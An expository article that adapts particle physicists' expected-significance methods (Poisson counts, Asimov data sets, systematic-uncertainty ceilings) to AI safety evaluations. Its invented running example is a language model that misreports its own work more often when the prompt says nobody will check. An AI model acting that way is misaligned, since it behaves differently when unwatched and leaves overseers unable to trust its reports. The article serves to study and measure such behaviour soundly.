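# Expected significance with more data as a forecast of whether an AI safety result will replicate

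## The question and the terms it needs

Expected significance is how strong the statistical evidence for a new particle or process should become after a given amount of further data, if the particle or process is real. Particle physicists use this number to plan experiments. They compute it before they analyse the data, and often before they build the detector, because funding agencies want to know that an expensive experiment can answer its question, as Junk and Lyons explain in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020). Such forecasts also shape long-range plans. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN stopped in June 2026 for a four-year upgrade, after which it should collect around six times the data gathered so far. According to CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026), physicists expect the full data set to reveal Higgs bosons produced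 in pairs.

AI safety teams face a smaller version of the same problem. A team tests a model, or looks inside it for the mechanism behind some behaviour, and finds something that looks worrying but could be chance. It can report the result, drop it, or pay for more runs. Reporting a fluke leads other people to spend time on it and makes the next warning easier to ignore. Dropping a real effect may leave a dangerous behaviour in a model that millions of people use. More runs cost money, and they take much longer if people read the transcripts. It would help to know in advance how convincing the result will look after another thousand runs, which the physicists' calculation seems to predict.

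### An invented example

The following example is hypothetical. A team suspects that a language model misreports its own work more often when the prompt says that nobody will check that work. The team writes 20 scenarios, each a different task with that remark in the prompt, and runs the model 20 times on each, for 400 runs in total. A judge, here a second model with written instructions, decides whether the first model misreported its work in each run. It flags 16 runs, or 4%. The team assumes a baseline rate of 2%, based on earlier tests without the remark. If the remark makes no difference, 400 runs should produce about 8 flags, and the team got twice as many.

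### The terms

The null hypothesis is that there is nothing new to find. In a particle search, this means that known processes account for all the data. In the example, it means that the remark has no effect and the model still misreports its work in 2% of runs.

Physicists call the events they expect under the null hypothesis the background, and any events on top of those the signal. The example has a background of 8 flagged runs, and the best estimate of its signal is the excess, 16 − 8 = 8 runs. This estimate is rough because the background count also varies by chance, and nobody can tell from the 16 transcripts which flagged runs the remark caused.

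Integrated luminosity measures how much collision data an experiment has. Its usual unit is the inverse femtobarn, which Hattersley (2025), in *LHC delivers a record number of particle collisions in 2025*, equates with about 100 million million collisions. Integrated luminosity is useful because expected event counts are proportional to it. A process expected to occur once in one inverse femtobarn of data should occur 100 times in 100 inverse femtobarns. In the example, the number of runs plays the same role, so with 800 runs the team would expect 16 flags from the background alone.

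A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as the data in hand. For counts of rare, independent events physicists use the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing *n* events when μ are expected is

P(n) = e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!

In the example, the p-value is the probability of 16 or more flags when μ = 8, which is about 0.008. So if the remark changes nothing, about 1 in 120 batches of 400 runs would still contain at least 16 flags. This calculation assumes that the 2% rate is right and that the 400 runs are independent, and a safety team cannot count on either.

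The Particle Data Group (2025), which publishes the standard reference work of the field, points out that a p-value is not the probability of a hypothesis. A p-value of 0.008 therefore does not mean there is a 0.8% chance that the remark has no effect. Lyons (2023) illustrates this in *Five sigma revisited*: the probability that a murderer eats toast for breakfast may be 60%, while the probability that someone who eats toast for breakfast is a murderer is about one in a million.

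Very small p-values are hard to picture, so physicists restate them as a significance, Z, in units of sigma:

Z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable (the bell curve), and Z is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a fraction *p* of the curve's area lies. The example's *p* of 0.008 becomes 2.4 sigma. This conversion only changes the units, and the data need not follow a bell curve. Some authors count fluctuations in both directions, which doubles the probability for a given sigma, and *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) notes that both versions are in use. The one-sided version is the natural choice when only an excess would count as a signal, as in the example.

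| Significance | Chance of a background fluctuation at least this large | Flags needed in the example, out of 400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 0.023 (1 in 44) | 15 |
| 3 sigma | 0.00135 (1 in 741) | 19 |
| 5 sigma | 0.000000287 (1 in 3.5 million) | 27 |

Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. Suppose the remark really raises the rate to 4%. A batch of 400 runs then contains 16 flags on average and reaches the 19 needed for 3 sigma only about 26% of the time. If the team accepts the p < 0.05 threshold common in other sciences, 14 flags are enough and the power rises to about 73%.

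A replication tests an earlier result on a fresh sample, using an analysis rule fixed beforehand. Junk and Lyons write that the common way to do this in particle physics is to run the experiment longer and analyse the new data. For the example, that would mean judging another 400 runs in the same way and counting them separately. Pooling all 800 runs would give a more precise estimate but would not be a replication, because the total would still include the 16 flags that raised the suspicion. A fresh sample will have different random fluctuations, but any fault in the apparatus or the judge will carry over.

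### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The observed significance measures how strong the evidence is now, and in the example it is 2.4 sigma. The team can calculate it without assuming how large the effect is.

Expected significance measures how strong the evidence should become if the effect is real. *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics* (Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues, 2010) defines it as the median significance under an assumed signal. The paper also justifies estimating that median from a single artificial "Asimov" data set instead of thousands of simulated experiments. If the true rate is 4%, then 1,600 runs should contain about 64 flags, where background alone would produce 32, and the expected significance is close to 5 sigma. Because this figure is a median, about half of all such experiments would fall short of it even if the signal were exactly as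 strong as the team assumed.

The chance that a fresh sample will confirm the result depends on the true rate, which the team doesn't know. With another 400 runs and a threshold of p < 0.05, that chance is about 73% if the true rate is 4%, about 32% if it is 3%, and about 3% if the remark does nothing. To get a single figure, the team has to average the chance over the rates that remain plausible. Statisticians call that average predictive power.

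Expected significance estimates only how strong the evidence should become if the effect is real, so it can't help determine whether the effect is real. The forecast for 1,600 runs is near 5 sigma even if the remark makes no difference, because the 4% is an assumption in the calculation.

Physicists publish the observed and expected figures side by side, so the two are harder to mix up. In *Evidence for the dimuon decay of the Higgs boson in pp*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) reported a 3.4 sigma excess for the decay of a Higgs boson into two muons, where it had expected 2.5. Its previous search for the same decay had found 2.0 sigma, where it had expected 1.7. Both results were somewhat luckier than forecast. The forecasts relied on the decay rate predicted by the Standard Model, the established theory of particles. The safety team has no theory that predicts its 4% and can get that number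 only from the same 16 flags it wants to check. This is probably the biggest difference between the two settings.

### Evidence at 3 sigma, discovery at 5

By convention, physicists claim "evidence for" something at 3 sigma and "discovery of" it at 5 sigma. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) describes journals as very reluctant to allow the word "discovery" in a title, abstract or conclusion when the result is below 5 sigma.

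The number 5 comes from experience rather than a theorem. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year in its histograms. A 4-sigma fluctuation has a probability of about 1 in 32,000, so chance alone would produce several 4-sigma bumps a year and hundreds at 3 sigma, but one at 5 sigma only about every 35 years. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, retell this history and treat the rule as a crude correction for the look-elsewhere effect, the higher chance of a false alarm when people search many places. Rosenfeld advised experimenters to treat a bump below about 5 sigma only as a reason to repeat the experiment, which fits the safety team rather well.

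Results since then have mostly supported him. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS, the two large general-purpose experiments at the LHC, saw an excess of photon pairs at 750 GeV, which disappeared in the larger data samples of 2016. A false claim also does a lot of harm to a physics collaboration. Thousands of people sign its papers, and Junk and Lyons mention the embarrassment of withdrawing a discovery and the damage to later credibility.

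A high threshold also allows for mistakes about the background. Lyons (2012), in *Discovery or fluke*, gives an example with 16 events, coincidentally the same count as in the invented example. Against an expected background of 3.1, 16 events amount to 5 sigma. If radioactive contamination might raise the background to 4.4, a count of 16 or more becomes a hundred times as probable, and the excess looks much less promising.

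Collecting more data sometimes turns a weak signal into a discovery. When two experiments at the Tevatron, an American collider, first saw signs of the top quark, their p-values were of order 10⁻³, which the physicists judged too weak for a discovery. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* reports that with about twice the data and an identical analysis procedure, the p-values fell to 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and both teams claimed to have observed the particle. Those values correspond to 4.8 and 4.6 sigma, slightly below the official threshold, but there seems to have been little objection.

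Physicists themselves question the 5 sigma threshold. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) has a section on the "mythology" of 5 sigma, which objects that one fixed level ignores how surprising the claim is. A lower threshold is reasonable for a process that established theory already predicts, and even a very high significance can't make up for a faulty instrument. Measurements that seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light had reached 6 sigma before the cause turned out to be a loose fibre-optic cable. In Symmetry's *New discovery?*, which tells that story, the physicist Bob Cousins says the decision depends on what one believed beforehand and the consequences of an error. In AI safety, unlike in physics, missing a real effect may well do more harm than a false alarm. Waiting for 5 sigma would be hard to defend if the effect were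 a dangerous behaviour in a model about to go on sale.

### No shared threshold in AI research

AI research has no counterpart to the 3- and 5-sigma convention, and for a long time much of it used no statistical tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences up to 2024 that each introduced a benchmark (a standard test) for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Newer guidance is more demanding but lets each team choose its own significance threshold. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes questions about how evaluators chose the number of runs and whether they justified their significance level, but it doesn't prescribe a level. In medical AI, researchers are still working out acceptable thresholds for many metrics, according to *A primer on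 evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026).

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says that medicine came to demand powered, pre-registered trials only after failures such as thalidomide, and that AI safety evaluation is at an earlier stage. Some teams do report statistical power. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether AI agents that refuse harmful requests in words also refuse to act on them, had about 252 runs per model and condition, enough to detect differences of 10 to 13 percentage points with 80% power. A comparison of that size would usually miss a shift from 2% to 4%.

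The invented result, at 2.4 sigma, would therefore count as significant in any field that uses p < 0.05, but particle physicists would not call it "evidence". A team has to choose a target before it can work out how many more runs it needs. If the true rate is 4% and the runs are independent, the example should reach 3 sigma after about 600 runs in total and 5 sigma after about 1,600.

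## How physicists compute expected significance

To forecast significance, physicists use theory and simulation to predict how many events the signal and the background should produce, then calculate how significant those counts would be. A safety team could copy the statistical calculation with few changes.

### From simulated collisions to expected counts

A theory that predicts a new particle usually predicts a cross-section, which measures how likely a collision is to produce that particle. Physicists express cross-sections in units of area, such as the picobarn, and integrated luminosity in units of inverse area, so multiplying the two gives a number of events.

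The detector will miss some of those events, and the physicists will discard others. They keep only events that pass a list of cuts, which might require two jets (sprays of particles) with a combined mass in a certain range. To find out how much of the signal would survive, they simulate it. One program generates collisions according to the theory, another imitates the detector, and the physicists then apply their cuts to the simulated events as they would to real ones. The selection efficiency is the number of selected events divided by the number generated, as an exercise in *The terascale tutorial* (2024) defines it. The expected signal is then

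s = integrated luminosity × cross-section × efficiency

Some papers split the last factor into an acceptance and an efficiency. *CheckMATE 2* (2016), which describes software for testing new theories against LHC searches, does this. *Practical Statistics for the LHC* (2015) uses the same factors and notes that theory predicts the cross-section, the accelerator controls the flux of particles, and simulation supplies the acceptance and efficiency.

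In a recent example, Rasineni and Bhavishya (2026) planned a search for dark matter produced together with a Z boson, described in *Hadronic Mono-Z Dark Matter Sensitivity with Flow Matching on CMS Open Data*. They had 2.256 inverse femtobarns of CMS data from 2015 and simulated 5,000 signal events for each of three models. The models differ mainly in the mass of the "mediator", a hypothetical particle that connects dark matter to ordinary matter. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

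| Mediator mass | Cross-section (picobarns) | Selected out of 5,000 | Efficiency | Expected signal events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GeV | 1.204 | 116 | 2.3% | 63 |
| 200 GeV | 1.050 | 487 | 9.7% | 231 |
| 500 GeV | 0.544 | 848 | 17.0% | 208 |

The heaviest mediator has less than half the cross-section of the lightest but over three times as many expected events, because its events pass the cuts much more often.

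About 1.44 million real events passed the same selection, and nearly all of them must be background. A count that large varies by about 1,200 by chance alone, so even 231 extra events would not stand out. Rasineni and Bhavishya therefore added a far stricter cut, based on how unusual each event looks compared with the background. They considered only cuts that left at least 20 background events, because the cut that looks best in a noisy scan may do so by chance. With the cut they chose, they forecast significances of 2.9, 7.6 and 7.4 sigma.

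The invented example needs no such simulation. The expected background is 8 flags, and if the remark doubles the 2% rate, the expected signal is another 8.

### The likelihood and its unknowns

Physicists next put the expected counts into a likelihood, a function that gives the probability of the observed data for each possible setting of the model's unknowns. The unknown they care about is the signal strength, μ, which multiplies the predicted signal. (μ no longer stands for an expected count here.) At μ = 0 there is no signal, and at μ = 1 the signal is exactly as large as predicted. If an experiment only counts events, and observes *n* of them, the likelihood is the Poisson probability of *n* when μs + b are expected:

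L(μ) = (μs + b)ⁿ e^(−(μs + b)) / n!

Most real analyses sort events into a histogram and multiply together one such factor for each bin.

The signal strength is seldom the only unknown. The predicted counts also depend on nuisance parameters, such as the true background rate and the efficiency or calibration of the detector. Physicists don't run the experiment to measure these, but wrong values would distort the result. They write θ for the whole set and let the values vary in the fit. To constrain these values, they make control measurements by counting events in data where they expect little or no signal, and they multiply the likelihood by a Poisson factor for each control count. In the example, the baseline rate is a nuisance parameter. The team could have estimated it from a batch of runs without the remark, but assumed 2% instead.

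### The discovery statistic q₀

To test whether there is a signal at all, physicists compare how well the data fit with and without one. The comparison is the profile likelihood ratio:

λ(0) = L(0, θ̂₀) / L(μ̂, θ̂)

The denominator is the maximum likelihood when the signal strength and nuisance parameters are all free to vary, with μ̂ and θ̂ as their best-fitting values. The numerator is the maximum likelihood when the signal strength is fixed at zero, with θ̂₀ as the best-fitting nuisance parameters under that restriction. The fit can therefore raise the background as far as the control measurements allow to explain an excess without a signal. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that a model without a signal fits the data about as well as one with a signal.

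Cowan and colleagues turn the ratio into a statistic for discovery:

q₀ = −2 ln λ(0) if μ̂ ≥ 0, and q₀ = 0 if μ̂ < 0

Physicists set q₀ to zero when there are fewer events than the background predicts. A deficit isn't evidence for a signal that can only add events, though a large one might well mean that something is wrong with the background estimate.

In the example, assume for the moment that the 2% is exactly right, so there are no nuisance parameters to fit. The probability of exactly 16 flags when 8 are expected is 0.0045. The best fit is an expected count of 16, which gives a probability of 0.099. The ratio of these two probabilities, λ(0), is 0.045, so q₀ is 6.18 and its square root is 2.49.

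That square root is the significance, Z = √q₀. This follows from a result that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1943. For large samples, the estimated signal strength μ̂ follows a normal distribution around the true value with some standard deviation σ, and −2 ln λ(0) is close to (μ̂/σ)². So √q₀ is approximately μ̂/σ, the number of standard deviations between the estimated signal strength and zero. If there is no signal, μ̂/σ follows a standard normal distribution, and the p-value is the area of its upper tail beyond the observed value.

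### Simulating thousands of experiments

So far this gives the significance of data already in hand. For a forecast there are no data yet, so physicists can invent some. Basso (2021), in *Generalized asymptotic formulae for estimating statistical significance in high energy physics analyses*, describes the procedure:

1. Simulate many experiments that contain only background, and calculate q₀ for each.
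2. Simulate many experiments that contain the background and the assumed signal, calculate q₀ for each, and take the median.
3. Find the fraction of the background-only experiments whose q₀ is above that median. This is the median p-value.
4. Convert it to a significance.

These simulated experiments take less computing than the simulated collisions above, since each can consist of a few random counts, but many are needed. For most points on his graphs, Basso simulated 50,000 experiments under each hypothesis, each requiring two fits. Even 50,000 is too few to reach the discovery threshold of 5 sigma. A p-value of 1 in 50,000 corresponds to about 4.1 sigma, and only one in 3.5 million background-only experiments exceeds 5 sigma. Cowan and colleagues estimate that a 5 sigma forecast could require about 10⁸ simulated measurements, of which around 29 would lie beyond the threshold. Physicists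 who study a theory with several free parameters would have to repeat all this for each combination of values.

### One artificial data set instead

The shortcut is to calculate q₀ once, on an artificial data set in which every count equals its expected value. In the example, that count is 16 flags. If the team had also planned a control batch of 400 runs without the remark, its count would be 8. The counts don't have to be whole numbers, because the factorials in the likelihood cancel in the ratio.

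Cowan and colleagues named the Asimov data set after Isaac Asimov's short story "Franchise", in which a single voter, chosen as the most representative, replaces the whole electorate. Physicists had already used such data sets on intuitive grounds.

The Asimov data set gives the median significance because sorting experiments by estimated signal strength, μ̂, also sorts them by significance. If all the experiments that might happen when the assumed signal is real were lined up in order of μ̂, the middle one would have a μ̂ equal to the true value, since μ̂ varies symmetrically around it. A larger μ̂ always means a larger q₀, and a larger q₀ always means a larger Z, so the middle experiment also has the median significance. The Asimov data set is built so that fitting it returns exactly the true signal strength, which gives it the same q₀ as the middle experiment.

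The relation between p and Z is curved, so the average Z does not correspond to the average p-value. Cowan and colleagues therefore use "expected significance" to mean the median. The argument also holds a little more widely than Wald's approximation, because it needs only that μ̂ has the right median and that q₀ rises with μ̂. Both can be true when μ̂ isn't quite normally distributed.

The shortcut also makes it easy to combine searches. For Asimov data, the values of q₀ from independent searches add up, so two searches with an expected significance of 3 sigma each have a combined expected significance of √(9 + 9), or about 4.2 sigma. Combining real data still requires a joint fit with a single signal strength.

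Careful users check the Asimov shortcut against simulated experiments. *Accessing CKM suppressed top decays at the LHC* (2023), a forecast for rare decays of the top quark, computed its expected significances with Asimov data to save computing time. It first confirmed, for several versions of the analysis, that the median significance from simulated experiments was nearly the same.

### The formula for a counting experiment

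When the background is known exactly, the whole calculation reduces to one line. The best-fitting signal strength makes the expected count equal to the observed one, so μ̂s + b = n. Leaving out the factorial, which cancels, the logarithm of the likelihood is n ln n − n at the best fit and n ln b − b without a signal. Twice the difference is

q₀ = 2[n ln(n/b) + b − n]

For the Asimov data set, replace *n* by its expected value, s + b, and take the square root:

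Z = √(2[(s + b) ln(1 + s/b) − s])

With s = b = 8, the bracket is 16 × 0.693 − 8 = 3.09, and Z = 2.49.

A much older rule of thumb is s/√b. A background count with mean *b* has a standard deviation of √b, so this ratio measures the expected excess in units of the background's random variation. For the example, it gives 8/2.83 = 2.83 sigma, about 14% more than the full formula. Expanding the logarithm for small s/b reduces the full formula to roughly (s/√b) × (1 − s/6b), so the two agree only when the signal is small compared with the background. Many collider searches meet that condition, but the example doesn't because its signal is as large as its background.

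Physicists still use both versions. Students following *The terascale tutorial* choose their cuts by S/√B, which is reasonable for a first look. *CMOS Image Sensors for CEvNS Detection at Nuclear Reactors* (2026), a study of whether camera-type chips could detect neutrinos from a reactor, uses the full formula instead of S/√B because the expected number of events is so small.

The example's exact p-value, 0.0082, corresponds to 2.40 sigma. A count with a mean of 16 also has a median of 16, so 2.40 is the true median significance. The formula's 2.49 is slightly too high, and s/√b is much too high.

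### The band around the median

The result of any single experiment will differ from the median by chance. Cowan and colleagues show that the middle 68% of experiments fall within one sigma of the median significance. If the forecast is 5 sigma, about one experiment in six should end up below 4 sigma and about one in six above 6, even if the signal is exactly as strong as assumed.

The band has this width because √q₀ is the estimated signal strength, μ̂, divided by its standard deviation, and any quantity divided by its standard deviation has a standard deviation of 1. In the example, an assumed strength of 1 gives an expected significance of 2.49 sigma, so the standard deviation of μ̂ is 1/2.49, or 0.40. The estimated strength should usually fall between 0.6 and 1.4, and the significance between about 1.5 and 3.5 sigma. This range corresponds to 12 to 20 flags. The exact significances of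 those counts are 1.2 and 3.5 sigma, so the approximation is rather poor at the lower end, where it overstates the significance of an unlucky result.

ATLAS expected a significance of 2.5 sigma for the Higgs boson's decay to two muons and observed 3.4. By the same rule, the band around the forecast runs from 1.5 to 3.5, so the observed result was fairly lucky, just inside the upper edge.

An experiment with a forecast of 5 sigma has only a 50% chance of reaching 5 sigma, which may be too low if the experiment is expensive. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (Demortier and Lyons, 2014) discusses a stricter definition of sensitivity, proposed by the physicist Giovanni Punzi. He defines it as the signal strength at which the experiment has a high chance, such as 95%, of making a discovery. By the rule for the band, that requires an expected significance of about 5 + 1.64 = 6.6 sigma. An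 experiment that meets this standard will reject the background-only hypothesis at 5 sigma, exclude a signal of the assumed strength at 95% confidence, or both. A safety team that reports only a median forecast may well spend the money and get neither result.

### How accurate the shortcut is when counts are small

The derivation assumes large samples, and 8 expected flags is not a large sample. Several groups have tested how badly this matters.

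Cowan and colleagues compared the formula with simulated counting experiments that estimated the background from a control measurement of equal size. When √q₀ was 4, the exact significance was within 10% of 4 if the expected background was above about 4 events. The approximation needs a larger background to be accurate for more extreme results. The approximate distribution of q₀ was accurate up to a q₀ of about 10, or 3.2 sigma, with an expected background of 2 events, and beyond 5 sigma with 20. Basso also found excellent agreement in more complicated set-ups, including one with a signal of 10 events and two backgrounds of 1 and 5 events.

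In *Testing the approximations described in "Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics"*, Burns and Fisher (2011) independently checked the approximation against a full calculation by software from the Tevatron experiments. The two agreed within 5 to 10% in most tests, but the approximation failed when there were too few events or when an uncertainty was much larger in one direction than in the other. These tests are of limited use for the example because they concerned excluding signals rather than discovering them, and a typical test used a million simulated events.

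*Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty* (Canonero and Cowan, 2026) is the newest and most relevant test. It covers expected backgrounds as low as one event, where √q₀ tends to overstate the significance. Part of the error arises because counts are whole numbers. A smooth bell curve approximating a stepped distribution passes through the middle of each step, so in effect it includes only half the probability of getting exactly 16 flags. Including half gives a p-value of 0.0060, or 2.51 sigma, which is close to the formula's 2.49. By convention, a p-value includes the full probability of the observed count, which gives 0.0082, or 2.40 sigma.

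Canonero and Cowan correct for this by evaluating the formula half a count lower, at n − ½. They also adjust √q₀, here called *r*, to bring its distribution closer to a true bell curve:

r* = r + (1/r) ln(u/r), where u = √n ln(n/b)

In the example, n − ½ is 15.5, which makes *r* 2.35, *u* 2.60 and r* 2.39. The adjustment comes from the statistician Ole Barndorff-Nielsen. Canonero, Brazzale and Cowan (2023) explain in *Higher-order asymptotic corrections and their application to the Gamma Variance Model* that the ordinary approximation's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample grows, while the adjusted approximation's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(3/2). Four times the data therefore halves the first error and reduces the second to an eighth.

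The table compares the methods for three cases. The middle case is the example, and the right-hand case is the example with 1,600 runs.

| Method | s = 4, b = 1 | s = 8, b = 8 | s = 32, b = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s/√b | 4.00 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Counting formula | 2.85 | 2.49 | 4.97 |
| Counting formula with both corrections | 2.64 | 2.39 | 4.92 |
| Exact Poisson probability | 2.68 | 2.40 | 4.93 |

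More runs do not make s/√b more accurate, because its error depends on the ratio of signal to background, which stays the same. The counting formula does become more accurate with more data, and even with 8 expected background flags it is off by only 0.09 sigma, which is small compared with a band of plus or minus 1 sigma. For a single count with a known background, there is little reason to approximate, since a spreadsheet can calculate the Poisson probability. The approximations are useful when the likelihood contains many bins and nuisance parameters.

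### When more data lower the median

In *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments*, Bhattiprolu, Martin and Wells (2020) object to using the median as the measure of expected significance. They show that the exact median significance can fall when an experiment takes more data or reduces its background.

In the example, suppose the true rate is 4%. With 400 runs, the median experiment has 16 flags against an expected background of 8, which is 2.40 sigma. With 415 runs, the expected background rises to 8.3 and the expected total to 16.6, but the median is still 16 because a count has to be a whole number, so the significance falls to 2.28 sigma. At 418 runs, the median moves up to 17 and the significance jumps to 2.53 sigma. A graph of median significance against the number of runs therefore has a sawtooth shape. More simulation doesn't smooth it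 out, because the jumps are not random noise. The chance of exceeding 5 sigma has the same defect.

As a replacement, Bhattiprolu and colleagues recommend what they call the exact Asimov significance. It keeps the idea of a single data set with every count at its expected value, but uses the exact Poisson probability in place of the large-sample formula. To handle fractional counts such as 16.6, they rewrite that probability with gamma functions, which extend factorials to numbers between the integers:

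p = γ(s + b, b) / Γ(s + b)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. For whole numbers the result is the Poisson probability, so the example again gives 2.40 sigma. The expected significance changes smoothly between whole numbers and always rises with more data. The older counting formula is also smooth, but Bhattiprolu and colleagues find that it lies near the top of the sawtooth and is therefore somewhat optimistic.

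They regard the various definitions as "simply different answers to different questions" and don't claim to have found the one correct measure. The objection matters most to someone comparing two slightly different designs, who might choose the worse one because of where a tooth falls. A shift of a quarter of a sigma is unlikely to change a team's decision about whether to pay for another few hundred runs.

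*Statistical significances and projections for proton decay experiments* (2022) also changes the criterion for discovery. An ordinary p-value depends only on the background and the observed count, so an excess can count as a discovery even if the experiment had almost no ability to detect the proposed signal. The paper's alternative measure also depends on the size of that signal and is always more conservative. If the proposed signal is zero events, no observed count qualifies as a discovery.

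### Where the assumed signal comes from

All of these methods take the value of *s* as given. In particle physics it normally comes from theory, and physicists fix it before they look at the data. The standard example is the search for the Higgs boson. The Standard Model did not predict the particle's mass, but given a mass, it predicted how often the LHC would produce the particle and how it would decay. *Prospect for the Higgs searches with the ATLAS detector* (2009) could therefore present the median discovery significance for a range of masses up to 600 GeV, assuming 10 inverse femtobarns of data. It did so months before the LHC's first collisions and three years before the discovery.

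A theoretical prediction can still be inaccurate, or the theory may be false. Rasineni and Bhavishya warn that more precise calculations would probably raise their cross-sections by 10 to 40%, and their dark matter particles may not exist. But a prediction fixed before the data are collected can't be inflated by a lucky fluctuation in them. The safety team's signal of 8 flags is the excess it has already seen, so its forecast for another 400 runs is the same 2.4 sigma it started with.

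## Projecting to more data when the uncertainties are known

Suppose the team takes its own 4% as correct and asks how more runs would change the expected significance. The calculation takes one line of algebra if the baseline is known to be exactly 2%. If the baseline is uncertain, more runs raise the expected significance much less, and beyond a certain point they hardly raise it at all.

### The square-root rule

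An experiment that collects *k* times as much data under the same conditions expects *k* times the signal and *k* times the background. In the counting formula, the ratio s/b stays the same and everything else under the square root grows by a factor of *k*:

Z(k) = √(2[(ks + kb) ln(1 + s/b) − ks]) = √k × Z(1)

With *k* times as much data, the signal grows *k*-fold, but the random variation in the background grows only √*k*-fold. Significance therefore grows with the square root of the amount of data, so doubling the significance takes four times the data.

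The example starts at 2.49 sigma with 400 runs. Reaching a median significance of 5 sigma takes (5/2.49)² = 4.04 times as many, or about 1,620 runs in total. Each further batch of runs adds less significance. The first 400 runs give 2.5 sigma, the next 400 add 1.0, and the 400 after that add 0.8.

That gives the team only an even chance of reaching 5 sigma. For an 80% chance, the median has to be 0.84 sigma higher, at 5.84, which takes about 2,210 runs. This estimate is slightly optimistic because the number of flags varies a little more than the one-sigma band allows when a signal is present. An exact Poisson calculation gives a 76% chance at 2,210 runs and 80% at about 2,320.

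### A baseline that could be wrong by 30%

Suppose the assumed 2% has an uncertainty of 30%, a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. The expected background is then 8 ± 2.4 flags in 400 runs and 32 ± 9.6 flags in 1,600. In general the uncertainty is σ_b = fb, where *f* is a fixed fraction. It grows in proportion to the signal, so the ratio of signal to uncertainty stays the same however many runs are added.

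To put this into the forecast, physicists can treat the uncertainty as if it came from a control measurement. Basso derives the formula for a control region in which the experiment counts *m* background events and expects τ times as many as in the signal region. The background estimate is m/τ, with a standard deviation of √m/τ. Setting that equal to fb gives m = 1/f² and τ = m/b. The expected significance is then

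Z = √(2[n ln(n/b̂) + m ln(b/b̂)])

where n = s + b is the expected count and b̂ = (n + m)/(1 + m/b) is the best-fitting background if there is no signal.

With f = 30%, *m* is 11.1, so the uncertainty is equivalent to having a control batch with about 11 flags, which at a rate of 2% means about 560 runs without the remark. If the remark does nothing, the background that best fits both the 16 flags in the test batch and the 11 in the control batch is 11.3 instead of 8. The excess over 11.3 is smaller, so the significance falls from 2.5 sigma to 1.8.

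### The ceiling

More runs with the remark raise that figure only a little. To find the limit, let *n* and *b* grow without bound while r = s/b stays fixed. The first term in the formula equals n[ln(1 + m/b) − ln(1 + m/n)]. When *b* and *n* are very large, the two logarithms are close to m/b and m/n, so the term approaches m(n/b − 1), which is mr. The second term approaches −m ln(1 + r). Since m = 1/f², the ceiling is

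Z_max = √(2[r − ln(1 + r)]) / f

In the example *r* is 1, so the ceiling is 0.783/0.3, or 2.6 sigma.

| Runs with the remark | Baseline exactly 2% | Uncertain by 10% | Uncertain by 30% | Uncertain by 30%, simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 6,400 | 9.9 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 7.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

A more intuitive argument gives the same number. With unlimited runs that include the remark, the team would know that the rate with the remark is 4%, but would learn nothing more about the rate without it. If the remark made no difference, the control batch should have contained about 22 flags, but it contained 11. That shortfall is a 2.6 sigma fluctuation, however many times the team runs the prompts with the remark.

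The last column of the table uses the formula many people would try first, s/√(b + σ_b²), which adds the two variances. Its ceiling is r/f, or 3.3 sigma, because it treats the 0.6-point standard deviation as fixed, and 4% is 3.3 such standard deviations above 2%. But if the true baseline were 4%, the number of flags in the control batch would vary more, so a count as low as 11 would be less surprising than the formula implies.

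Choosing 2.6 rather than 3.3 changes the p-value tenfold. If the team's 30% comes from counting flags in a control batch, 2.6 is the better figure. If the 30% is a judgement about how far earlier tests might differ from the new ones, nobody knows how likely a baseline of 4% is, so the forecast depends on a guess about the tail of a distribution.

The team cannot expect to reach 5 sigma unless it knows the baseline to better than about 16%. An uncertainty of 16% corresponds to about 41 control flags, or roughly 2,040 control runs, and with exactly that many the team would still need unlimited runs with the remark.

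The ceiling exists only because *f* stays fixed. If the team makes one control run for every test run, *f* shrinks as the data grow, and the expected significance again grows with the square root of the data, though from a lower starting value. With 400 runs of each kind it is 1.65 sigma, and reaching 5 sigma takes about 3,680 of each. Physicists therefore distinguish statistical uncertainties, which shrink as the counts grow, from systematic uncertainties, which don't shrink merely because an experiment takes more data. More control runs reduce the statistical uncertainty from a poorly measured baseline, but not the systematic uncertainty from a judge that makes different mistakes on the two kinds of prompt. *f* also leaves out any background that nobody has thought of.

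### Forecasting pairs of Higgs bosons

Physicists make this kind of projection in the search for pairs of Higgs bosons. The rate at which the LHC produces pairs depends on how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with itself, which physicists have barely begun to measure. Pairs are about 1,000 times rarer than single Higgs bosons (Wang 2024, *Prospects for single and di-Higgs measurements at the HL-LHC*).

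ATLAS and CMS have combined their searches for Higgs boson pairs in data from the LHC's Run 2 (2015–2018). *Combination of ATLAS and CMS searches for Higgs boson pair production* (Zhang, 2026) reports a significance of 1.1 sigma, compared with an expected 1.3. The measured signal strength was 0.8 times the Standard Model prediction. Random variation contributed an uncertainty of about 0.6 to 0.7, theory 0.2 to 0.4, and the detectors and methods about 0.3. Because random variation is the largest of these, more data should help a great deal at first.

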